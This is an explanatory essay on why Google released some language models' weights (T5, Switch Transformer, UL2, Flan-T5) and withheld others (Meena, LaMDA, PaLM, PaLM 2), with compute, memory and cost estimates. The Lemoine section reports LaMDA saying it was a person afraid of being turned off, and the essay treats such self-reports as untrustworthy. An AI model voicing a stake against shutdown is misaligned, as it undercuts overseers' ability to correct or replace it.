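When Google brought the app to New Zealand that October, it said its testers had found that LaMDA could still produce stereotypes based on gender or cultural background (Google, 2022). The model also sometimes failed to answer harmless questions because it could not tell them from hostile ones. Google added filters for banned words and phrases and methods for keeping conversations on topic. It said these measures had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

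The restrictions made LaMDA harder to study. Deborah Raji, a specialist in auditing AI models, told The Verge that outsiders could get only a "skewed understanding" of the system because Google controlled which prompts they could use. Google did this because it expected some offensive replies, but a researcher with three narrow demos could not repeat the safety tests in the LaMDA paper or find out what the model did without its filter.

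### Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, drew attention by claiming that LaMDA was sentient. He had sent the company his argument and transcripts of nine conversations. In one of them, the chatbot said it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Google put Lemoine on leave for breaking confidentiality. He had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical treatment of the chatbot.

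According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that nothing supported Lemoine's claim and a good deal contradicted it. The company later fired him, saying that he had violated its employment and data-security policies. The LaMDA paper gives a reason to distrust the chatbot's statements about itself. Given only an opening message saying that it was Mount Everest, LaMDA stayed in character in 91% of its replies. In the same paper, released in January, months before the controversy, Thoppilan and colleagues warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems.

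Lemoine, a former employee in dispute with Google, later said that the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the May 2022 conference but decided against it when his conclusions began causing controversy internally. Google announced AI Test Kitchen at that conference, so if Lemoine is right, it had probably been considering a less restricted release. His account does not suggest that Google was about to publish the weights.

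### The December 2022 meeting and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became popular. At a Google staff meeting in December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA "for a while", according to Entrepreneur. Dean acknowledged that chatbots met a real need, 9to5Google (2022) reported. But he said that Google had to move more conservatively than a small startup because it faced much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information. Both accounts draw on a CNBC report.

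Pichai and Dean worried that a bad chatbot would damage trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Dean also mentioned bias, toxicity and such models' tendency to "make stuff up". He said Google wanted to use language models more prominently in its products, and Pichai told staff the company had a lot planned. Dean said it was "super important we get this right", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

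Their concern about false answers was consistent with the LaMDA paper, in which more than a quarter of factual replies lacked support from a known source. Their concern was also about a chatbot with Google's name on it. If an outside developer built a chatbot on LaMDA, people might still blame Google for what it said, but they would be less likely to confuse it with Google Search. The press reports do not mention any discussion of the weights at the meeting.

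Less than two months later, on 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. Selected testers would try it first. Google chose a "lightweight" version of LaMDA for Bard because it needed much less computing power, which let the company serve more people. Pichai also said that outside developers would get an API, at first running on LaMDA, to build their own applications, but he did not offer them the weights.

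Google told the Journal that it often reconsidered the conditions for releasing a product. It said it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it was imperfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Google added that LaMDA's safety and accuracy had improved over the years, but its explanation shows that competition and public interest had also changed the timing. In an email to employees that February, Pichai wrote that some of Google's most successful products had not been the first of their kind and had earned users' trust over time.

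In March, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* described it as an experiment with a limited number of exchanges in each conversation. The post included one of Bard's mistakes, an incorrect scientific name for a common houseplant. By then Google was willing to let the public see LaMDA make errors under the company's name, but it still withheld the weights of even the small version.

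## PaLM (2022 to 2023): a detailed description, no weights, then an API

On 4 April 2022, while Google was still testing LaMDA internally, it announced PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which had 540 billion parameters, about four times as many as LaMDA. Google explained in detail how it had built PaLM but never published the weights. Outsiders could not use the model until March 2023, when the company opened an API to selected developers.

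### The results Google announced

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, more than it had used for any previous model, according to *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). A system called Pathways coordinated the chips, which were in two clusters.

Google tested PaLM mainly with few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples followed by a new problem. PaLM beat earlier large models, including GPT-3 and LaMDA, on 28 of 29 widely used tests of English. It also solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, when the prompt included eight examples with the intermediate steps written out. The previous best score, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and given a calculator and a separate program for checking answers. Children aged 9 to 12 averaged 60%.

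Without the weights or an API, nobody outside Google could check PaLM's results by running the model. Biderman (2022), in *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model*, describes running into this problem on the day of the announcement. She had written a task for BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 150 tests, and wanted to know how PaLM had done on it. Google had published a graph of average scores, but she couldn't find the raw data.

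### What Google disclosed

Solaiman divides what a developer can release into three categories: the model itself, material that helps others assess its risks, and material that helps them rebuild it. Google published a good deal about PaLM's risks and how it was built, but did not release the model itself.

Google described PaLM in enough detail for *Transformer models* (2023), an independent catalogue, to list seven changes to the standard Transformer design. One changed the order of calculations within each layer. A layer has an attention part, which relates each word to the words before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Most models run the two parts in sequence, but PaLM runs them at the same time and adds the results, which makes better use of the chips. Biderman was pleased to see this because the idea came from people at EleutherAI, the open research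 collective she belongs to.

Partly because of this design, PaLM's training ran at 57.8% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed, which Narang and Chowdhery called the highest figure yet for a language model of this scale. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, according to *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to calculating the computing power behind AI models.

Google also described the training text, which consisted of 780 billion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, social media conversations and computer code. About 22% of it was in languages other than English and 5% was code. To help others assess the risks, the PaLM paper included a model card, a standard summary of a model's intended uses and test results, and a datasheet, which describes the training data. The paper also reported tests for bias and, as Biderman noted, for memorisation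 of the training text.

Google continued to publish details of PaLM after the launch. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, November 2022) explained how to divide the model among many chips so that it would answer quickly. Engineers elsewhere could apply the method to their own models, but not to PaLM, because Google had not released its weights.

### A passage on ethics, but no reason for withholding the weights

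In a short section of their announcement called "Ethical Considerations", Narang and Chowdhery warn that models trained on web text carry potential risks. They say developers should document these risks, and they point to the model card, datasheet and bias tests. They add that people need to test a model for a particular field and task before they can properly judge the possible harms. They also mention continuing research on the risks and benefits of these models and on "guardrails against malicious uses of language models".

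Google did not release the weights or offer a demo, and the section doesn't discuss either option. The remark about guardrails is the closest it comes to giving a reason. Google had a reason to wait if it thought that good protections against misuse did not yet exist, but Narang and Chowdhery do not make that argument.

The difficulty of testing PaLM could equally support wider access. Google could not test the model for every possible use in medicine, law or education, and outside specialists could not test it without access. Many of these tests would have needed only an API, though, so this is a better argument for letting people use PaLM than for publishing its weights.

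Google also didn't say whether privacy or copyright affected its decision. Privacy was probably less of a problem than with Meena, since PaLM went through its training text only about once. The books in the training data could have been an obstacle, as they later were for Google's Griffin models. When Google announced Meena, it said that it was weighing the risks and benefits of releasing the checkpoint, but it didn't discuss a release when it announced the much larger PaLM two years later.

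### Could outsiders have run PaLM?

Publishing PaLM's weights would have made little difference if the model was too large for anyone else to run. PaLM is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory. At two bytes per parameter, its 540 billion parameters take up 1.08 terabytes. High-end AI accelerators of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone would have needed at least fourteen of them.

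A running model also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for each token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This can take more space than the weights. Pope and colleagues calculated that a conventional model of PaLM's size would need 3 terabytes to handle 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens at once. PaLM needs far less because the 48 parts of its attention mechanism share one set of stored results instead of each keeping its own. The dimensions in their paper imply that PaLM needs about a quarter of a gigabyte for one conversation of that length, which would easily fit in the space left on fourteen accelerators.

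Google used more hardware than this because it wanted speed. Pope and colleagues ran PaLM on 64 TPU chips with 32 gigabytes each. With 1,920 tokens of conversation already stored, the system could read a 64-token message and write a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds. They compared their results with published tests of Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model run on 16 to 32 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Fourteen such accelerators is therefore a reasonable minimum for PaLM, but servers often hold eight, so a lab would probably have used sixteen.

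Rounding each weight to a single byte would also have halved the memory needed. Pope and colleagues did this "without noticeable quality loss", and *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) used rounded checkpoints for all its PaLM experiments. At one byte per parameter, the largest PaLM model fits on seven accelerators.

This was still far beyond a home computer but within reach of a well-equipped university or a company that could rent two servers. Solaiman notes that industry and public bodies were also setting up shared computing facilities for researchers who could not run large models on their own machines.

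Google also trained PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but did not release those either. The table shows how much memory the weights of each version need.

| PaLM version | At two bytes per parameter | 80 GB accelerators | At one byte per parameter | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 8 GB | 1 |
| 62 billion | 124 GB | 2 | 62 GB | 1 |
| 540 billion | 1,080 GB | 14 | 540 GB | 7 |

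The smallest PaLM had fewer parameters than the largest versions of T5 and BlenderBot, which were both already public, so practical difficulty cannot explain why Google withheld it. The decision fits Solaiman's finding that models released more openly generally had fewer than six billion parameters.

Researchers could have used the smaller models to study how a model's abilities change as it grows, since Google trained all three versions on 780 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made this kind of comparison within several families of models, looking for tasks on which smaller models do no better than chance and larger ones clearly succeed. PaLM was the first model to succeed on some of these tasks. Biderman wrote that one feature in the PaLM paper would be "a god-send" if people had the checkpoints. Since they didn't, she expected the interesting papers on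 how such models learn to come from Google.

### What it would have cost to build another PaLM

Without the weights, outsiders could only train a similar model themselves. A common rule gives the number of arithmetic operations this takes:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The number six is the count of operations per weight for each training token. To predict a token, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds four more for the backward pass, in which the training program works back through the network to calculate how to change the weights.

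*CWM* (2025) explains that the backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass because it involves two calculations for each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that the program can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the program needs to move back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes two operations per weight, so the backward pass takes four. The forward pass takes another two, for a total of six.

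The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, but this is usually a small part of the total in large models. It also assumes a dense model. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, one counts only those parameters.

For PaLM, the calculation is:

**6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations**

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the same figure and puts it at roughly eight times the computation used to train GPT-3. The rule gives 2.9 × 10²³ operations for the 62-billion-parameter version, slightly fewer than for GPT-3, and 3.7 × 10²² for the smallest version.

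A TPU v4 chip can perform up to 275 trillion operations per second. At the efficiency Google reported, 6,144 chips would need about 30 days to train the largest PaLM. The 64 chips on which Pope and colleagues ran the finished model would need almost eight years to train it. Both figures are best cases because they exclude breakdowns and repeated work.

Stanford University's annual AI Index estimated in 2024 that training PaLM took more than $12 million worth of computing, according to Silicon Republic's *The cost of training AI is surging, report warns*. The estimate was based on the price of renting chips, and Google probably paid less because it owned its chips. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that such estimates cover only the final training run. They put the computing for a whole project, including experiments and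 failed attempts, at 1.2 to 4 times as much. For PaLM, that would mean roughly $14 million to $48 million, plus the researchers' pay.

Google's paper would have saved another lab some of those experiments. The lab would still have had to collect its own training text and find thousands of chips, which would have cost far more to buy than to rent. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, compared with $40 million for the electricity and the share of the hardware's value used up in training. A few large companies could have afforded to repeat Google's work, but most of the researchers who had built on BERT and T5 could not.

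As with LaMDA, improving the finished model took much less computation than training it. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes how Google trained the largest version further on 1.3 billion tokens. This took 512 chips about five days and added 0.16% to the original computation. The two smaller versions needed only 64 chips. Google also fine-tuned PaLM on Python code and, in a version called Flan-PaLM, on written instructions. Researchers outside Google could read about these improvements but could not try their own, because they did not have the weights.

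### The PaLM API and MakerSuite

Google announced the PaLM API on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI announced GPT-4. In February, Pichai had said that Google's developer API would run on LaMDA at first, but Google named the service after PaLM.

At launch, only developers Google had selected could use the PaLM API, in what the company called a private preview. Huffman and Woodward (2023), in *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, promised a waiting list soon. Businesses could get the same models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, but Google initially limited that access to "trusted testers" too, according to Kurian (2023), in *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace*.

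Huffman and Woodward said Google was starting with an "efficient" model and would add other sizes later. They did not give its number of parameters, so developers could not tell whether they were using one of the three models Google had described in 2022. If the model failed a test that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had passed, a researcher would not know whether the published result was wrong or the API model was smaller.

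MakerSuite was a browser tool for trying out prompts and exporting them as code. Google said the tool would also let developers generate extra training examples and tune a model. The tuning would be parameter-efficient, which generally means training a small set of parameters, often newly added ones, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This takes less compute than training the whole model and often works well, but it allows smaller changes than Google could make with the full weights. The tuning was also partly still planned, since Kurian wrote that MakerSuite would get custom tuning "over time".

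Both posts described the API as "easy and safe". Huffman and Woodward wrote that Google had built its models according to its AI Principles and that developers would be able to test and adjust the safety controls for each application. They gave no safety test results for the model.

Kurian presented the launch as part of a commitment to "making AI accessible to everyone", but Google still decided who could use the API. For developers it accepted, the API was in one respect more accessible than a file of weights. Huffman and Woodward pointed out that customers would not have to host the model themselves, and hosting one as large as PaLM would have taken a lot of money and work.

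### What API users still could not do

Developers using the API could not run PaLM offline or examine its internal calculations, as is usual with hosted models. Crouse (2023) reported in *Google Cloud opens enterprise AI tools to developers* that Google would keep customers' data private and would not use it to train the model. That reassured businesses, but a hospital whose rules forbade sending patient records to another company still could not use PaLM on those records.

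Google could also restrict what people did with the service. In May 2023 it opened the API to a wider public preview and moved it to PaLM 2, PaLM's successor. Google's *PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service* (2023) allowed only adults in certain regions to use the preview, and only for personal or internal testing and prototyping. A developer could build a trial version of an app but could not offer it to customers.

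According to the PaLM API's technical reference page, developers accessed even the versions they had tuned themselves through Google's servers, so they had no copy to run elsewhere. The page is now headed "PaLM (decommissioned)", and Google calls the API a legacy service and directs developers to its successor, Gemini. By contrast, people who downloaded T5 in 2019 can still use it.

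## Switch Transformer, UL2 and Flan-T5: models Google still released

Google withheld the weights of Meena, LaMDA and PaLM, but between 2020 and 2023 it still released the weights of mT5, Switch Transformer, UL2 and Flan-T5, which all build on T5 or borrow its design. The largest of these released models has about three times as many parameters as PaLM.

### mT5 and Switch Transformer

mT5, from October 2020, is a version of T5 that learned from text in 101 languages. Its five sizes range from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), so the largest is five times the size of Meena. Google published the weights nine months after it had said it was still evaluating whether to release Meena's. In *mT5* (2020), its researchers wrote that this kind of work had succeeded partly because people released checkpoints,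 and that they were continuing "this tradition".

Switch Transformer followed in January 2021. One of its three designers was Noam Shazeer, who also worked on Meena and LaMDA. In *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), they tried to give a model more parameters without making it do more arithmetic. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward part of each layer. Switch Transformer replaces that part, in some layers, with a set of alternatives called experts, each with its own weights. A small network called the router gives every expert a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and sends the token to the likeliest expert only:

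**pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)**

Here hᵢ is the score of expert i and pᵢ is its probability. If three experts score 2, 1 and 0, for example, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token goes to the first expert, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by 0.67. Because the probability affects the output, training can improve the router along with the experts. Training also includes a penalty that discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts.

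The largest version, Switch-C, has 2,048 experts and 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses only about 1.5 billion of those parameters per token, according to *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the paper on a later sparse model from Google. PaLM uses 360 times as many, and even the largest T5 does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token as Switch-C.

With the same computing budget, Switch-C reached a given accuracy at predicting missing words four times faster than the largest T5, but it was not always better at other tasks. On SQuAD, a reading test, it scored 87.7, compared with 89.6 for Switch-XXL, which has a quarter as many parameters but does about ten times as much computation per token. A partly trained Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a group of reading and reasoning tests, below T5's earlier score of 89.3.

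Switch-C is also awkward to use. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* gives its size as 3.1 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill 39 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 14 for PaLM's. According to the card, the model is not "ready-to-use" without fine-tuning because it has only learned to fill gaps in text. In the card's example, Switch-C adds the words "man", "beer", "a" and "salt" to a sentence about someone walking into a bar.

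The exact date Google published these weights is unclear. The June 2022 version of the paper links to all the checkpoints, and the file history on Hugging Face (2022) shows that its staff began adding a copy that November. Google may therefore have released Switch-C well over a year after announcing it, by which time the company had better models.

### UL2

T5 and Switch Transformer worked well after fine-tuning but poorly from a prompt alone. Google's researchers designed UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, to work well in both cases. They trained it on a mixture of three exercises: filling short gaps in a text, filling long or very frequent gaps, and continuing a passage from where it breaks off (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, *UL2*, 2022).

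The mixture helped UL2 on a test of summarising news articles after seeing one example. The score measured how many two-word sequences a summary shared with one written by a person. The largest T5 scored 0.1, UL2 8.6, the largest LaMDA 5.4 and the largest PaLM 12.2. Anyone could therefore download a model that beat LaMDA at summarising, although this is weak evidence of which was better at conversation.

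UL2 was much weaker at mathematics. It solved 4.4% of the GSM8K school problems when prompted to write out its steps, and 10.2% when it also had a calculator and a vote among several attempts at each problem. PaLM had solved 58%.

Tay and colleagues noted that successful work on step-by-step prompting had used LaMDA, PaLM or OpenAI's models, which were "not available as public checkpoints". Google itself had withheld LaMDA and PaLM. In Google's announcement, *UL2 20B* (Tay and Dehghani, 2022), the two lead researchers offered UL2 as a substitute that would let others study the technique "at an accessible scale".

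The announcement appeared on 14 October 2022, but Tay, in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, dates the release to the second quarter of that year. He also says that UL2 and Flan-T5 both carry the Apache licence. Hugging Face lists the same licence for Switch-C, the European Open Source AI Index lists it for the original T5, and mT5 has it too. The licence lets people use, change and sell the software if they keep the legal notices. A company could therefore sell a product built on Flan-T5, while the terms of the PaLM API preview did not allow companies to sell products built on that API.

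### The same training applied to T5 and PaLM

Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a model Google released and one it withheld. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, a Google paper from October 2022, applied the same fine-tuning method to T5 and PaLM. Google released the weights of Flan-T5 in five sizes, up to 11 billion parameters, but did not release any version of Flan-PaLM.

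Instruction tuning turns existing datasets into instructions with correct answers. A film review labelled "positive" can become a request to judge the reviewer's opinion, with "positive" as the correct answer. Reversing the pair gives a second task, which is to write a positive review. Researchers then fine-tune the model on many of these tasks so that it learns to follow instructions it has not seen before.

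Google's collection had 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Some prompts contained only an instruction, some added solved examples, and others asked for the reasoning as well as the answer. In *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), Google's researchers measured how much each ingredient mattered by leaving it out. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on several benchmarks, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When the test prompts included a few solved examples, the model scored 52.4% on MMLU after the full training, but only 38.7% if the training had left out prompts with examples. A 175-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Meta scored 47.1%.

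The next table uses scores that Tay and colleagues collected. It includes Flan-UL2, a version of UL2 with the same training, which Google released in early 2023. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people. "With steps" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Weights | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU with steps | BIG-Bench Hard with steps | Average |
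|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | Public | 55.1 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 47.6 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | Public | 55.7 | 45.9 | 52.2 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | Withheld | 59.6 | 47.5 | 56.9 | 44.9 | 52.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | Withheld | 73.5 | 57.9 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 67.2 |

The average for the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM differs from the 49.9 published by Tay and colleagues because the four scores in their table average 52.2. Tay's blog post repeats the published figure to argue that Flan-UL2 had almost caught up, but Flan-UL2 was about three points behind, not one.

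Google's documentation also makes Flan-T5 look slightly better than it is. T5X's *Models*, the company's list of public T5 checkpoints, states that the largest Flan-T5 beats the "much larger" 62-billion-parameter PaLM on BIG-Bench Hard, but only Flan-T5 had instruction tuning in that comparison. With the same tuning, PaLM leads by 2.2 points.

Even so, the tuning made a large difference. Before it, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 25.9% on MMLU, about what random guessing among four answers would give. In January 2023 Google also released the code for generating the tuning data. Longpre and colleagues wanted to democratise research. They complained that non-public data, "as in the case of GPT-3 and others", kept researchers from analysing and improving such methods, though much of PaLM's training text wasn't public either.

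Google released the tuning method and data used for Flan-PaLM, so neither can explain why it withheld the model. Its release of Flan-T5 shows that it had no general objection to publishing models that follow instructions.

Comparing Flan-T5 with Flan-PaLM is less helpful for identifying Google's motive, because T5 and PaLM differ in too many ways. Flan-PaLM was larger and far more capable, which made it more valuable to competitors and potentially more useful to people who wanted to misuse it. A company worried about either competition or misuse would have withheld it. PaLM was also trained on books and social media conversations, while T5's training text was already public.

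Google's decisions to release Flan-T5 and withhold Flan-PaLM probably followed from its earlier decisions about T5 and PaLM. Instruction tuning adjusts existing weights, so publishing Flan-PaLM would have given outsiders most of what Google had withheld when it announced PaLM in April 2022. T5 had been public for three years, and outsiders could already fine-tune it to follow instructions, as other researchers had done.

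Google's decision to withhold the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM is more puzzling. The model scored only a few points higher than Flan-T5 on most of these tests, and its weights would have fitted on two accelerators. Based on scores alone, Google would have had little reason to release Flan-T5 but not this model. It may have made a single decision for the whole PaLM family, or it may have cared about abilities that the four scores didn't measure. Tay warned that the Flan models had trained mostly on academic tasks with short answers, which made them less suitable for open-ended use.

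### What Google released and what it kept

GLaM, which Google announced in December 2021, is a sparse model with 1.2 trillion parameters. It sends each token to two of 64 experts. Because these experts are much larger than Switch-C's, GLaM uses 96.6 billion parameters per token, about 64 times as many as Switch-C. It beat GPT-3 on average across 29 tests while doing about half as much arithmetic per token.

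GLaM did much better than Switch Transformer on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. It answered 75.8% of the questions correctly after seeing one example. Du and colleagues compare this with 47.5% for Switch-C after fine-tuning, although that score seems to belong to Switch-XXL in the Switch Transformer paper. They also tested GLaM for bias and toxicity, and warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. The Switch Transformer paper has no section on either subject, yet Google released that model and withheld GLaM's weights.

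Gopher and Chinchilla came from DeepMind, which Google's parent company Alphabet ran as a separate lab until merging it with Google's Brain team in April 2023. Gopher has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion but performed better, because DeepMind used the same amount of computation to train it on much more text. DeepMind published papers on both models and withheld the weights.

In the following table, the parameter count is for the largest version, and the date is when Google or DeepMind first described the model publicly.

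| Model | Date | Parameters | Dense or sparse | Built for dialogue | Paper | Outside access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | Oct 2020 | 13 billion | Dense | No | Yes | Download | Public |
| Switch Transformer | Jan 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Sparse | No | Yes | Download | Public |
| UL2 | May 2022 | 20 billion | Dense | No | Yes | Download | Public |
| Flan-T5 | Oct 2022 | 11 billion | Dense | No | Yes | Download | Public |
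| Meena | Jan 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense | Yes | Yes | None | Withheld |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | 137 billion | Dense | Yes | Yes | Limited app, then Bard | Withheld |
| GLaM | Dec 2021 | 1.2 trillion | Sparse | No | Yes | None | Withheld |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | 280 billion | Dense | No | Yes | None | Withheld |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Mar 2022 | 70 billion | Dense | No | Yes | None | Withheld |
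| PaLM | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | Dense | No | Yes | API from Mar 2023 | Withheld |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No | Yes, without the size | API and Bard | Withheld |

### Which rule fits the record

Google released Switch-C, which has more parameters than any withheld model of known size, so total parameter count does not explain which models it withheld. The number of parameters a model uses for each token is a better guide. By that measure, Google released nothing above 20 billion, and the largest versions of LaMDA, GLaM, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were all well above it. But Google also withheld Meena, the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, all smaller than models it released.

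Google withheld the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, and none of the released models in the table is a chatbot. But a policy of withholding chatbots can't explain why Google also withheld PaLM and GLaM, which were not built for conversation. A developer could have fine-tuned either one into a chatbot, but the same is true of UL2, which Google released.

The third possibility is that Google withheld its most capable models. Whether it did depends on how one measures capability. Google released UL2, even though it set records on about 50 tasks after fine-tuning. Tay and colleagues report the following SuperGLUE averages. The first column of scores is for models fine-tuned on the tests, and the second is for models given only a prompt with no examples.

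| Model | Weights | After fine-tuning | From a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion | Public | 89.9 | 52.5 |
| UL2, 20 billion | Public | 90.7 | 65.2 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | Withheld | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Withheld | 92.6 | 78.8 |

After fine-tuning, UL2 scored within two points of the largest PaLM, but from a prompt alone it was almost 14 points behind. Its prompt-only score of 65.2 is also generous, because it combines the best result on each test from different checkpoints; a single checkpoint averaged 63.0. The rule therefore applies more narrowly, in that Google withheld the models that were best at handling a new task from a prompt. This ability matters a great deal for an API because customers can use the model without training it first.

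Even this rule doesn't explain why Google withheld the small models. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM was worse than T5 after fine-tuning and no better than UL2 when prompted, but Google didn't release its weights. Perhaps Google made one decision for the whole PaLM family, or didn't want competitors to study the small version for clues about the large one. No public statement from Google settles this. The rule is also based partly on DeepMind's decisions about Gopher and Chinchilla, and DeepMind may have had its own reasons.

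A fourth rule, based on training data, fits at least as well. Google trained all the released models in the table on C4 or its multilingual version, both public, and added existing academic datasets for Flan-T5. The withheld models whose training data are known all used other text. Conversations, including those Google had collected for Meena, made up 28% of GLaM's training mixture, and books made up another 20%. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained on MassiveText, whose books Google later gave as the reason it could not release the larger Griffin models. Privacy or copyright concerns could therefore have produced much the same table as a policy of keeping the best models, and could also explain why Google withheld the 8-billion-parameter PaLM.

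But Google did not always follow this rule. It released BERT even though the model was trained partly on books. Public training text did not guarantee a release either, since Longpre and colleagues mark ExT5, another Google model based on T5, as not public. The two remaining rules are also hard to separate, because the choice of training text affects how good a model becomes. Tay and colleagues noted that C4 was known to work less well than the specially selected text used to train GLaM. Separating the rules would require a model that was trained only on public text and still matched PaLM when prompted, and the table doesn't contain one.

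## PaLM 2 (2023): an undisclosed size and new limits on publishing

On 10 May 2023, at its I/O conference, Google announced PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM. The company withheld the weights, as it had with Meena, LaMDA and PaLM, and this time it also withheld the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Three months earlier, according to The Washington Post, Google had told its researchers to hold back their papers until it had turned the work into products.

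### Four sizes and more than 25 products

PaLM 2 came in four sizes, named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn from smallest to largest. Ghahramani wrote in *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) that Google had trained the model on text in more than 100 languages, including scientific papers and public source code, to improve its translation, reasoning and programming.

Google announced more than 25 products and features that used PaLM 2. Bard, which had started on a small version of LaMDA, now ran on it, and the model also helped people write in Gmail and Google Docs. Google also trained specialised versions. Sec-PaLM explained what suspicious computer scripts do, and Med-PaLM 2 answered medical questions. Google planned to choose a small group of cloud customers to try Med-PaLM 2 that summer and help find out where it was safe and helpful.

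Gecko was small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection, so its hardware requirements were no reason to withhold the weights. Ghahramani directed developers to the API and Google's cloud service but did not offer them the weights.

The API had been open only to developers Google selected. On 11 May, *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview* (James and Tokumine, 2023) announced that developers in the United States could sign up and test prototypes for free. The API now ran PaLM 2, which could write more than 75 tokens per second and handle about 8,000 tokens at once. During the private preview, the restaurant chain Wendy's had used the API to match customers' requests to menu items, and the software company Vercel had built a tool that suggests video titles. Five Google engineers had used it to build an AI notebook, Project Tailwind, in a few weeks. Developers working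 on prototypes like these have little need for the weights.

Outsiders had waited eleven months for any access to PaLM. Anyone who could use Bard could try PaLM 2 almost immediately, but had much less information about it than about PaLM.

### What Google stopped disclosing

TechCrunch reported at the launch that Google had given no parameter count and few technical details beyond the type of chip and the software it used. Ghahramani told journalists that "larger is not always better". That may explain why Google stopped advertising the size of its models, but it is not a reason to keep it secret.

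Google was also vaguer about PaLM 2's training text than it had been about PaLM's. According to The Verge, the company listed only "web documents, books, code, mathematics, and conversational data".

A week after the launch, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) gave two of the missing numbers, citing internal documents. It reported that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens.

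| | PaLM (2022) | PaLM 2 (2023), from Google | PaLM 2, from CNBC's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Four named sizes, no counts | 340 billion |
| Training text | 780 billion tokens | No total | 3.6 trillion tokens |
| Contents of the text | Types of source, with some percentages | Five broad categories | No breakdown |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | – |

CNBC did not specify which of the four sizes had 340 billion parameters, though it was presumably the largest. CNBC put LaMDA's training text at 1.5 trillion tokens, but the LaMDA paper gives 1.56 trillion *words*, which would normally make a larger number of tokens. The two units may have been mixed up, either in the documents or in CNBC's reporting. CNBC's figure for PaLM matches Google's own.

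If CNBC's numbers are right, Google trained PaLM 2 on more than 10 tokens of text for each parameter, up from about 1.4 for PaLM. Google called this approach "compute-optimal scaling", which means choosing the model size and the amount of text together to get the best result from a given amount of computation. DeepMind had taken the same approach with Chinchilla.

The rule for estimating training computation gives, for a dense model:

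**6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

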